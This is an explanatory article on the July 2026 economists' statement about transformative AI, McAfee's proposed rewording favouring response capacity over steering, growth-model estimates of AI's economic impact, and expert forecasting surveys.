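# Expert statements on the economic impact of transformative AI, and whether governments should steer it or build the capacity to respond first

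## The July 2026 statement and the proposed rewording

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists disagree about how soon AI will have effects on that scale, who would be worse off, and what governments should do in the meantime. Some want governments to steer companies toward AI that raises the demand for human work. Others would leave development alone and improve governments' ability to help people once the effects appear. Still others see little reason to act before there is evidence of harm.

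On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short text titled "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy". Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, declined to sign it and published an edited version instead. McAfee calls the edits "textually minor", but they replace a call to steer AI with a call to get ready to respond to it. Several other critics of the statement also object to the word "steer".

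### What the signatories wrote

The statement has four sentences under three numbered points, 88 words by the count in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* has the full wording. In the opening sentence, which is only about the technology, the signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They do not say how they would measure that power.

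They then say that more powerful AI "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy", larger than the Industrial Revolution and "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Size and speed are separate claims, and neither comes with a number. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, is a little more definite about speed in the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He says steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and AI "may give us only a few years".

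The next sentence names one risk, "large-scale job displacement", and one opportunity, "major gains in living standards". Displacement means workers losing jobs or tasks to machines, whether or not they later find other work. Large-scale displacement is therefore a weaker prediction than mass unemployment. If new jobs appeared fast enough, millions of people could lose their jobs to AI over a decade and the unemployment rate could still end where it began.

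In the last sentence, the signatories write that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now", first of all to understand the economics of transformative AI. They must also set up "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society". Steering means using taxes, rules, public money or institutions to change the kinds of AI that companies build and how people use them, before anyone knows what the effects will be.

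In economics, a technology "complements" workers if it raises demand for their labour, and substitutes for them if it lowers it. The same software for drafting translations could complement translators if cheap drafts bring in a lot of new work that needs human revision, or substitute for them if most clients are happy with the draft. Economists also follow the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, which can fall even while everybody keeps a job. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the drive for signatures, has worked with the distinction between complements and substitutes for years. In a 2022 conversation with Korinek (Brookings 2022), he traced it to *Race Against the Machine*, one of his first popular books, which he wrote with McAfee.

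The statement's claims about technology and the economy are all hedged with "may" and "could", but its closing demand uses "must". Silicon Canals, a technology news site, interprets the step from one to the other as an argument that waiting for certainty is unreasonable if change might be very large and very fast. Korinek argues similarly in the press release that institutions cannot be improvised "in the middle of the transformation". This argument can hold even if the transformation is plausible rather than probable, but it requires that institutions be slow to build and that early action do little damage if the transformation never comes. The statement does not address that last condition, which critics challenge most strongly.

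The signatories do not ask for a pause in AI development. By contrast, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had organised a letter less than a year earlier to urge a halt to work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do many tasks better than people. The signatories also do not name any policy, and both supporters and opponents have complained about this.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has written that he could not have signed the initial version of the statement and that he helped revise it before its release. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes this account in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* and guesses that the passage about steering was included to get Acemoglu's signature. Acemoglu has argued for more than a decade that societies should redirect technology towards helping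 workers. He says he agrees wholeheartedly with the statement's ending, but does not say which words he supplied.

### Organisers and signatories

Four economists organised the statement. Brynjolfsson is a professor at Stanford University and directs its Digital Economy Lab, which released the text. Ajay Agrawal is a professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Tom Cunningham is a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do. Korinek, a professor at the University of Virginia, is on leave at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* gives his title there as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. Anthropic announced the appointment in March 2026 and described the job as leading research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity.

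The statement had a little over 200 signatories at release and close to 2,000 by the time of Axios' report two days later. Reuters counted 15 laureates on the morning of the release, in BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), while Stanford gives 16. The Associated Press repeated Stanford's figure later that day, in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

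More than half of the original signatories were economists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). They span an unusual political range, from Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz to Tyler Cowen, who usually favours free markets. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also signed, as did Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo, who served in Democratic administrations. The computer scientists include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the business figures include Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and the investor Vinod Khosla. Most signatories work at institutions in the United States and Europe. Görgen (2026) criticises this narrowness in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* because displacement would reach other countries too.

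Nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. The best known are Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, signed too. They all signed as individuals, and Silicon Canals points out that their signatures do not oblige the companies to disclose effects on jobs, slow a product down or pay for retraining.

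A signature is also weak evidence of what the signer believes. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu have disagreed for years about how much AI will raise productivity. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed but told *AI & Tech Brief* that the text was too weak (Guggenheim, 2026).

### McAfee's edits

McAfee and Brynjolfsson are friends who have written three books together (Lindsey 2026, *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee*) and co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. Brynjolfsson asked McAfee to sign the statement. McAfee responded in The Geek Way, in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, with a line-by-line commentary and his own version, which is six words shorter.

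| Subject | The statement | McAfee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of AI | "may become radically more powerful" | "is likely to become radically more powerful" |
| Comparison with the past | "larger than the Industrial Revolution" | "Like previous world-changing technologies" |
| Speed of the effects | "a vastly shorter time frame" | "might come quickly" |
| Good and bad effects | risks, then opportunities; both "could" happen | gains, then harms; both "will" happen |
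| Research | "understand the economics of transformative AI" | the same words |
| What to build | "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" | "capabilities" |
| What it is for | to "steer AI" | to "respond quickly and effectively" |

McAfee changed "may" to "is likely to" in the opening sentence, making it stronger, although he says that he copied it outright. His commentary shows that he intended the change, and his refusal to sign does not come from doubt about the technology.

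McAfee treats both the economic gains and the harms as certain to come and hedges only their timing, whereas the signatories hedge all their claims about the economy. He accepts that AI is improving "extraordinarily fast", but he does not think it will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. His reason is the gap between what a technology can do and what firms have worked out how to do with it.

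The proposed rewording puts living standards before risks. McAfee's reasons are that AI already has a poor public image and that economists generally believe the benefits of technical progress outweigh its drawbacks. The rewording also replaces the explicit mention of job displacement with "new risks, harms, and disruptions." That phrase is broad enough to include fraud or cyberattacks, but it gives readers less idea of what to prepare for.

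Removing the reference to the Industrial Revolution matters because many policy disagreements depend on whether people expect AI to resemble earlier world-changing technologies. If it does, the record of how economies adapted to those technologies is good evidence about what will happen next. If AI's effects are larger and much faster than anything before, that record is a poor guide, because past generations had time to adapt that this one may not get.

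McAfee refused because of the last change. He thinks the closing words express "upstream governance", his name for setting up rules and institutions before a technology has its effects. Steering is one form of it. He prefers permissionless innovation, the principle that people may use new technology without prior approval and that governments deal with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute who has long promoted the idea, contrasts it with the precautionary principle in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He compares the two to a green light and a red light, and allows for many mixtures in between. Permissionless innovation still leaves plenty of law in place. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that, in Thierer's view of AI, governments would go on enforcing existing laws and would help the industry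 regulate itself.

McAfee replaces steering with "the capabilities needed to respond", which he does not list. These are capabilities of institutions, not of AI models. For governments, the natural name is response capacity, meaning the ability to notice an economic shock, decide what to do and deliver help quickly. The rewording also drops the signatories' goal of AI that complements people. McAfee's version refers only to challenges to be met, without favoring any kind of AI.

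The proposed rewording keeps the request for research, on which the two old collaborators agree. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data is one of his highest priorities, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. One thing that is hard to measure is AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog*. Some draw on records of what workers use chatbots for, and others on judgements of what AI could do in principle. The measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs that people most often call threatened.

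### Three positions, and what "first" means

The two texts both call for early action, but one favours steering AI and the other favours building the capacity to respond. A tax that favours AI tools designed to assist nurses over tools designed to replace them is steering, because it changes what companies build. A faster system for paying unemployment benefits is response capacity, even if a legislature approves it years before anyone needs it, because it doesn't change the technology. A government could do both, and the statement does not rule that out.

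The remaining position is to do little until harm appears. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, holds it most firmly. On a Cato Institute podcast, he said that governments can react in real time if job losses occur, and he rejected even the call for more research because economists are already writing a great many papers about AI. Smith comes close to this view, since he thinks inaction may be right on the economy, but he wants action on the security threats from AI. McAfee opposes steering, as Cochrane and Smith do, but he also says "must act now". Response capacity takes time and money to build, so a government that starts only after harm appears will not have it in time.

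People who accept the forecast can still disagree about whether governments should steer or first build the capacity to respond. In *This is something*, the economist David R. Henderson agrees with the signatories' first two points, including what they say about the Industrial Revolution, but objects to the word "steer", which sounds to him like government control.

Whether steering or response capacity should come first is hard to answer because "first" can mean three things. It can mean earlier in time, as when a legislature repairs unemployment insurance one year and takes up AI taxes three years later. It can mean a larger share of money and attention while work on both continues. Or it can mean that one is necessary for the other. For example, a tax office cannot favour AI that complements workers unless somebody can tell which AI does so, and that requires much the same data a government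 needs to notice a shock. Conversely, if AI changed the economy faster than any benefits agency could cope with, some steering might be necessary before response could work at all.

These meanings can lead to different orderings. A database of job losses, for example, might have to exist before anything else is possible but cost very little, so it would come first in time and last in the budget. Acemoglu seems to mean importance when he writes that steering "must be a first priority". McAfee means time, since he writes that AI "doesn't yet require" a turn towards upstream governance, which leaves room for one later. Neither claims that the other's approach depends on his own. A government that can afford both therefore has reason to delay steering only if steering too early does harm, as McAfee believes it does.

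## How fast the models say AI could change the economy

How long governments have to build response capacity, or to decide whether to steer AI, depends on how fast AI changes the economy. Published estimates vary widely. In the best-known low estimate, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In some high-end scenarios, the whole economy eventually grows by 18% a year.

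An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, roughly a generation. At 10% it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 20% in under four, less than one US presidential term. If a country revises its pension or school system once a generation, an economy growing at 20% would double seven times between reforms.

Most of the estimates come from task models, which treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people, as they did with threshing when farmers bought combine harvesters. Economists who use these models disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how much money that will save, how much the economy depends on the remaining tasks, and what happens if AI also does research.

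### Acemoglu's low estimate

The low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024. He estimates how much AI could add in ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets per unit of labour and capital combined. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the TFP gain from small improvements equals the affected tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if packaging makes up a tenth of a bakery's costs and a machine does it for 20% less, the bakery's total costs fall by 2%.

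Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace Acemoglu's inputs to their sources. He starts with a 2023 estimate that language models could speed up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP. He then applies a finding from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) that using AI would be cost-effective in only 23% of the relevant tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. He estimates a 27% saving in labour costs by averaging a 14% gain among customer service agents and a 40% gain among analysts. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives about 0.66% more TFP after ten years.

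Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he expected a gain of about 0.55% over a decade, equivalent to 1% or 1.5% more GDP, and about 5% of tasks to be profitably automated, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He is cautious partly because most productivity studies cover easy, well-defined tasks, and he thinks AI is still poor at hard ones.

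AI can displace many workers even if it raises productivity only a little. If AI did a task for 5% less than a worker, an employer would have some reason to replace the worker, but a 5% saving on 4.6% of the economy would add only 0.23% to TFP. Acemoglu argues that automation in general barely raises productivity when machines are only slightly cheaper or better than people, however many firms install them. He can therefore expect little growth from AI and still want governments to steer it.

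### Changing the inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula and replace three of his four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Extra TFP after ten years | about 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel take the 57% from Acemoglu, which puts his result slightly above 0.66%. Each change looks moderate, but together they raise the estimate tenfold, to 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. With the lowest and highest inputs that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible, the estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

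Aghion and Bunel's largest change, the 60%, is also their least well supported. It comes from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require, and it is a share of tasks rather than of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar. Their change to the 23% is better supported, because that figure describes image software at the prices of the time and Acemoglu holds it constant for ten years. If computing became 22% cheaper every year, the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective would reach about 50% by the end of the decade. With a 50% annual fall in price, it would reach about 80%.

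Progress in AI has made every input out of date except labour's share of costs. The exposure figure reflects what language models could do in 2023. The 23% does not account for any fall in price since then. The studies behind the 27% tested early assistants that suggested a reply or a draft to a person, whereas current models also carry out long pieces of work by themselves. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu said his estimate would no longer hold if models could suddenly do far more than 4.6% of tasks, or if AI revolutionised science. He does not think either has happened. In the June interview he said very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

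Newer estimates from the same kind of model are higher than Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, add up projections for 65 American industries and get as much as 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Anthropic estimated in January 2026, from how people use Claude, that AI could add 1.8 points a year to productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after adjustments for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. Anthropic does not examine whether AI is worth its cost, reasoning that people who use Claude for a task have already decided that it is.

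Aghion and Bunel check their figure against history, without using a task model. If AI raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s, the increase would be 0.8 points. Both estimates are similar to their original figure. An extra point of growth on top of 2% would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to about 23. Governments have lived through changes of that size before, and McAfee's comparison of AI with "previous world-changing technologies" fits these estimates well.

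All of these figures leave out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because faster research could raise growth far more than cheaper office work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their own estimate omits this effect and may be a lower bound.

### Why one scarce task can hold back the rest

Acemoglu's multiplication works only for small changes. If AI made a large part of the economy's work almost free, the result would depend on how far people could replace expensive tasks with cheap ones. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which the mix of two tasks shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose reading scans becomes 10% cheaper compared with nursing. If the elasticity is 0.5, hospitals will use only about 5% more scan reading per hour of nursing, because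 patients still need nurses, and will spend a smaller share of their budget on scans than before.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula for total output Y has a simple form:

1/Y = a₁/y₁ + a₂/y₂ + a₃/y₃ + …

Each y is the amount of one task and each a is its weight. Each term, as a fraction of the total, equals the share of spending that goes to that task. If AI supplies some of the tasks in unlimited amounts, their terms fall to zero. If those tasks used to take a share s of all spending, 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its previous value, so output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software takes 2% of spending, so making it free multiplies output by 1.02. Making tasks that take half of all spending free doubles output, and raising that share to 90% multiplies output by ten.

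Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the formula for any elasticity σ below 1, which is (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). It produces these multiples of current output:

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
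| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford call the scarce tasks "weak links". In the middle column, making the first half of the economy free adds as much as the economy produces today, and making the next 40% free adds eight times that, so most of the gain comes at the end. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some work for several decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and sitting up at night with a confused elderly patient.

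The gains in the table also depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from automating all cognitive work from 19% to 240%. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and the estimate they cite, 0.4 to 0.5, is for labour and capital as a whole, not for individual tasks. The formula also holds everything else fixed, including the amount of work done on the remaining tasks. If displaced accountants became electricians and carers, output would rise by more than the table shows, though retraining them could take years.

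*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. One version of the economists' argument depends less on σ. As a task gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, so the tasks machines already do well count for little in s, and improving them further adds little. Growth then has to come from tasks machines have not yet taken over.

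### When AI also does the research

In ordinary growth models, people come up with new ideas, and the number of researchers grows slowly. If AI could do research, better AI would produce more research, which would produce better AI. This loop would speed up only if research effort grew faster than ideas became harder to find.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a simple model of progress in AI software. The quality of the software, A, grows at a rate of E^λ/A^β, where E is research effort, λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the research. In the paper's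 worked example, λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress about 31% faster, and progress becomes ten times faster after eight or nine doublings.

Better software alone does not make the economy bigger, because people still have to build and test things. Aghion and Bunel mention an AI system that proposed new materials, millions of which chemists would then have to test. Any such step that AI cannot speed up becomes a bottleneck in research. But a growing economy can pay for more chips and laboratories, which would strengthen the loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with these economic feedbacks included.

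Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the whole loop from historical data. They find that most past growth came from shifting tasks to machines, which improve much faster than people. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later TFP growth. In their model of the future, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They then run the model at two speeds.

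If machines keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This happens because the feedback loop eventually overcomes everything in the model that slows growth. Income in a real economy can't be infinite, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the loop.

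How fast growth accelerates depends on what Jones and Tonetti call Φ, a measure of how strongly the loop reinforces itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. In their slow case, Φ is 0.95 and growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but so slowly that nobody alive today would notice much. In their fast case, Φ is about 2, but the explosion still takes some 40 years because people do some of the essential tasks until near the end.

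These dates are less reliable than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks American industries had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". They estimate the gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement at 3.6 points a year or more, but it would be only 0.1 if the true pace of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported. The fast case also begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. Some critics think even the fast case is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

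In the model of Pascual Restrepo of Yale, growth is rapid but does not explode. His chapter, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), appears in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, three of the statement's four organisers, edited for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Restrepo assumes that AI can in principle do all work, given enough compute (computing power). In the long run, output then grows as fast as compute. If AI also does the science, output grows at the growth rate of compute times (1 + 1/β), where β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 2, compute growth of 10% a year would give economic growth of 15%.

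Restrepo finds no explosive growth because he takes the growth of compute as given. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a richer economy invests more in machines and research, which feeds back into growth. Much of the disagreement about explosive growth is therefore about how quickly an economy can turn extra income into more chips, power stations and robots. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's chapter for its clear definition of AGI and say its predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources. The chapter gives no estimate of when that world might arrive.

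### What happens to wages

Fast growth does not guarantee higher pay. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Automation makes workers less scarce by pushing them into the tasks that remain. More capital makes them scarcer, because the machines' output needs human work to go with it. As long as workers are scarce, wages rise. Once automation goes far enough, some workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

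They simulate four futures, with an elasticity between tasks of 0.5:

- In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2%.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth rises to 18% a year, a doubling time of just over four years. Wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete.
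- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three.
- In the last scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Around the ninth year, enough capital has built up to make workers scarce again, and wages recover.

Korinek and Suh's 18% growth rate rests on the assumption that each unit of capital in a fully automated economy produces 0.5 units of output a year. They subtract 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume, then divide the result by 2 to account for people's preference for steady consumption. If machines were less productive, growth would be slower, but wages would still collapse.

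With the same numbers, if a long tail of hard tasks always remains, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Beyond that rate, more automation slows wage growth, and above 18% wages collapse. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the actual rate has been 1.7% a year in American business since 1950 and about 4% in the computer industry. The two papers define tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that automation would have to become several times faster before it slowed wage growth, if the economy keeps adding capital freely.

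The condition about capital matters a great deal. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and workers stop being scarce after 25. Automating research instead raises the returns to everything, including labour. Labour could also stay scarce if people insist on humans for enough jobs that machines could do, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh also find that deliberately slowing automation could raise wages considerably in an AGI scenario, but would sacrifice a growing share of output. This is one of the few growth-model results that bear directly on steering.

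Restrepo is more hopeful about the level of wages but just as pessimistic about workers' share of income. In his model, nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with compute. If the compute needed to do a bookkeeper's job costs $30,000 a year, employers will not pay bookkeepers $40,000. Wages stay above zero because compute has other uses, and total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. But they stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of income falls towards zero as more of it goes to the owners of compute.

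Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher with AI because a group of workers could always set up a zone without it and live as before, so they must be earning at least that much outside the zone. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because his starting point is an economy in which no compute does any work. Machines already raise workers' wages today, and Korinek and Suh's simulations show that workers can lose that gain. In their model, wages after the collapse equal what people would produce with no capital at all, so the two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo's result is also about the sum of all wages, so an individual worker can lose badly while the total goes up.

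### How much time institutions have

The arrival date of transformative AI is an assumption in growth models, so they can't predict it. Korinek and Suh's 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in May 2023. Jones and Tonetti's dates depend on how fast machines will improve. The models can show how long various effects would take at a given speed of automation. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, a government would have about three years before wages collapsed, and in Jones and Tonetti's slow case it would have decades.

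Jones takes AI very seriously as a technology but leans towards a longer timeline. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his view in its title. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links delay the gains and may bring the risks forward. Nearly every link must improve before the economy grows much faster, while somebody who wants to cause harm needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. So even if growth is slow, some institutions would not have long to prepare.

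How much time workers have to adjust also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo compares two cases. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as compute gets cheaper, and workers gradually move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but automation requires a better algorithm, firms automate a task as soon as a model can do it. Employment in that task drops at once, and pay falls suddenly for people whose skills have no other use. Restrepo considers helping workers share these risks a central policy problem. An unemployment agency could expand with demand if automation were gradual, but it would need its staff, data and payment systems ready beforehand if automation were sudden.

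GDP and average wages would be poor early warnings. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, GDP looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or some tasks always need people. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, average wages rise before they collapse. A government that waited for trouble to appear in either measure could begin preparing only after the collapse had started. The share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year would be more useful to track, but Jones and Tonetti had to ask a chatbot for it because no statistical agency publishes it.

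## What economists and technology leaders expect

Growth models take the arrival of transformative AI as given, so estimates of when or whether it will arrive have to come from people's judgement. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 560 people, including 69 economists. Most of the economists expected AI to be much better by 2030 but the economy to grow only slightly faster than usual. Four months after the study came out, more than a hundred economists signed a warning that AI could transform the economy on an unprecedented scale.

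### Much better AI, slightly faster growth

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Besides the economists, it included 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The economists came from three groups: those who study AI, those who study technological change more broadly, and well-known economists in any field.

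Karger and colleagues wanted to separate two questions that people usually answer together, namely how good AI will get and what that will do to the economy. Respondents first forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, taking everything into account. They then gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy again for each level:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
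- With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62% chance, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

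Yet the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected economic growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. A shorter account, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, sets the economists' general forecasts beside those for rapid progress:

| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | All things considered | With rapid AI progress |
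|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Size of the US economy | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Labour force participation | 58% | 55% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in 2025. With rapid AI progress, economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last reached in 1939.

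The economists attributed about half of the fall in participation, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. The other half is hard to explain, because the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, expects participation to be 62.2% in 2050, with almost no decline from ageing or anything else. Either the economists are much more pessimistic than the budget office about the rest of the economy, or they attributed some of AI's effect to other causes.

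Economists in the study gave rapid AI progress only a 14% chance. When they assumed that AI would outperform people at most work by 2030, their median forecast for annual growth rose by just one percentage point, to 3.5%. At that rate the economy doubles in 20 years instead of 28. The US last grew faster than that over the decade ending in 2001, so the forecast does not suggest a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

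Economists gave several reasons for forecasting growth close to the trend. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after coming into wide use. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars and political instability could cancel some of the gains. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

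The argument about delays explains the forecasts for 2030 much better than those for 2050. If AI could do most work as cheaply as people by 2030, firms would have 20 years to reorganise around it, about as long as slow technologies took in the past. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth in 2050 has to believe in lasting obstacles, such as essential tasks that only people can do or laws that keep AI out of large industries. The lack of any precedent for growth above 10% is evidence against growth that fast, but it doesn't settle whether AI will differ from earlier technologies.

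The economists were very uncertain about their forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, their 80% interval for GDP growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, and for labor force participation it was 45.5% to 61%. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. Others doubted that the United States would still exist in such a world, or that its GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

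Karger and colleagues also calculated that most of the experts' disagreement came from different views of the effects of AI progress, rather than of the progress itself. Tom Cunningham, one of the statement's organisers, had argued the opposite in 2025, that economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. If Karger and colleagues are right, a more powerful model will not by itself change economists' minds, because many of them already expect one.

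### What the economists would do about it

The survey asked about six policies, and economists liked retraining best. About 72% supported a retraining programme for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation, and 20% opposed it. They thought it would raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI progress was rapid. That would offset less than a third of the fall they expected by then. They gave the policy only a 10% chance of becoming law.

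Economists were almost evenly split on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, with 37% in favour and 38% against. They expected it to lower labour force participation by two percentage points, which is a drawback if the aim is to keep people in work but matters less if there is little work available. The public was more supportive of basic income, at 48%, and disagreed with economists most sharply about a government job guarantee, which 57% of the public and 14% of economists supported.

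Three of the policies in the survey, retraining, basic income and modernised unemployment insurance, help people after AI has affected them. The policy closest to steering was a tax on computing power, which 46% of economists opposed. This is weak evidence of their views on steering in general, because the tax would make all AI more expensive, whether it helped nurses or replaced them, and the survey included no measures that favour one kind over the other.

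### Surveys in the summer of 2026

In June 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* surveyed 16 leading economists. According to Platformer, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain. Around the middle of the year, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, surveyed a panel that was gloomier about the near future. Fifty-two percent expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment over the next year, 35% expected a gain and 13% no effect.

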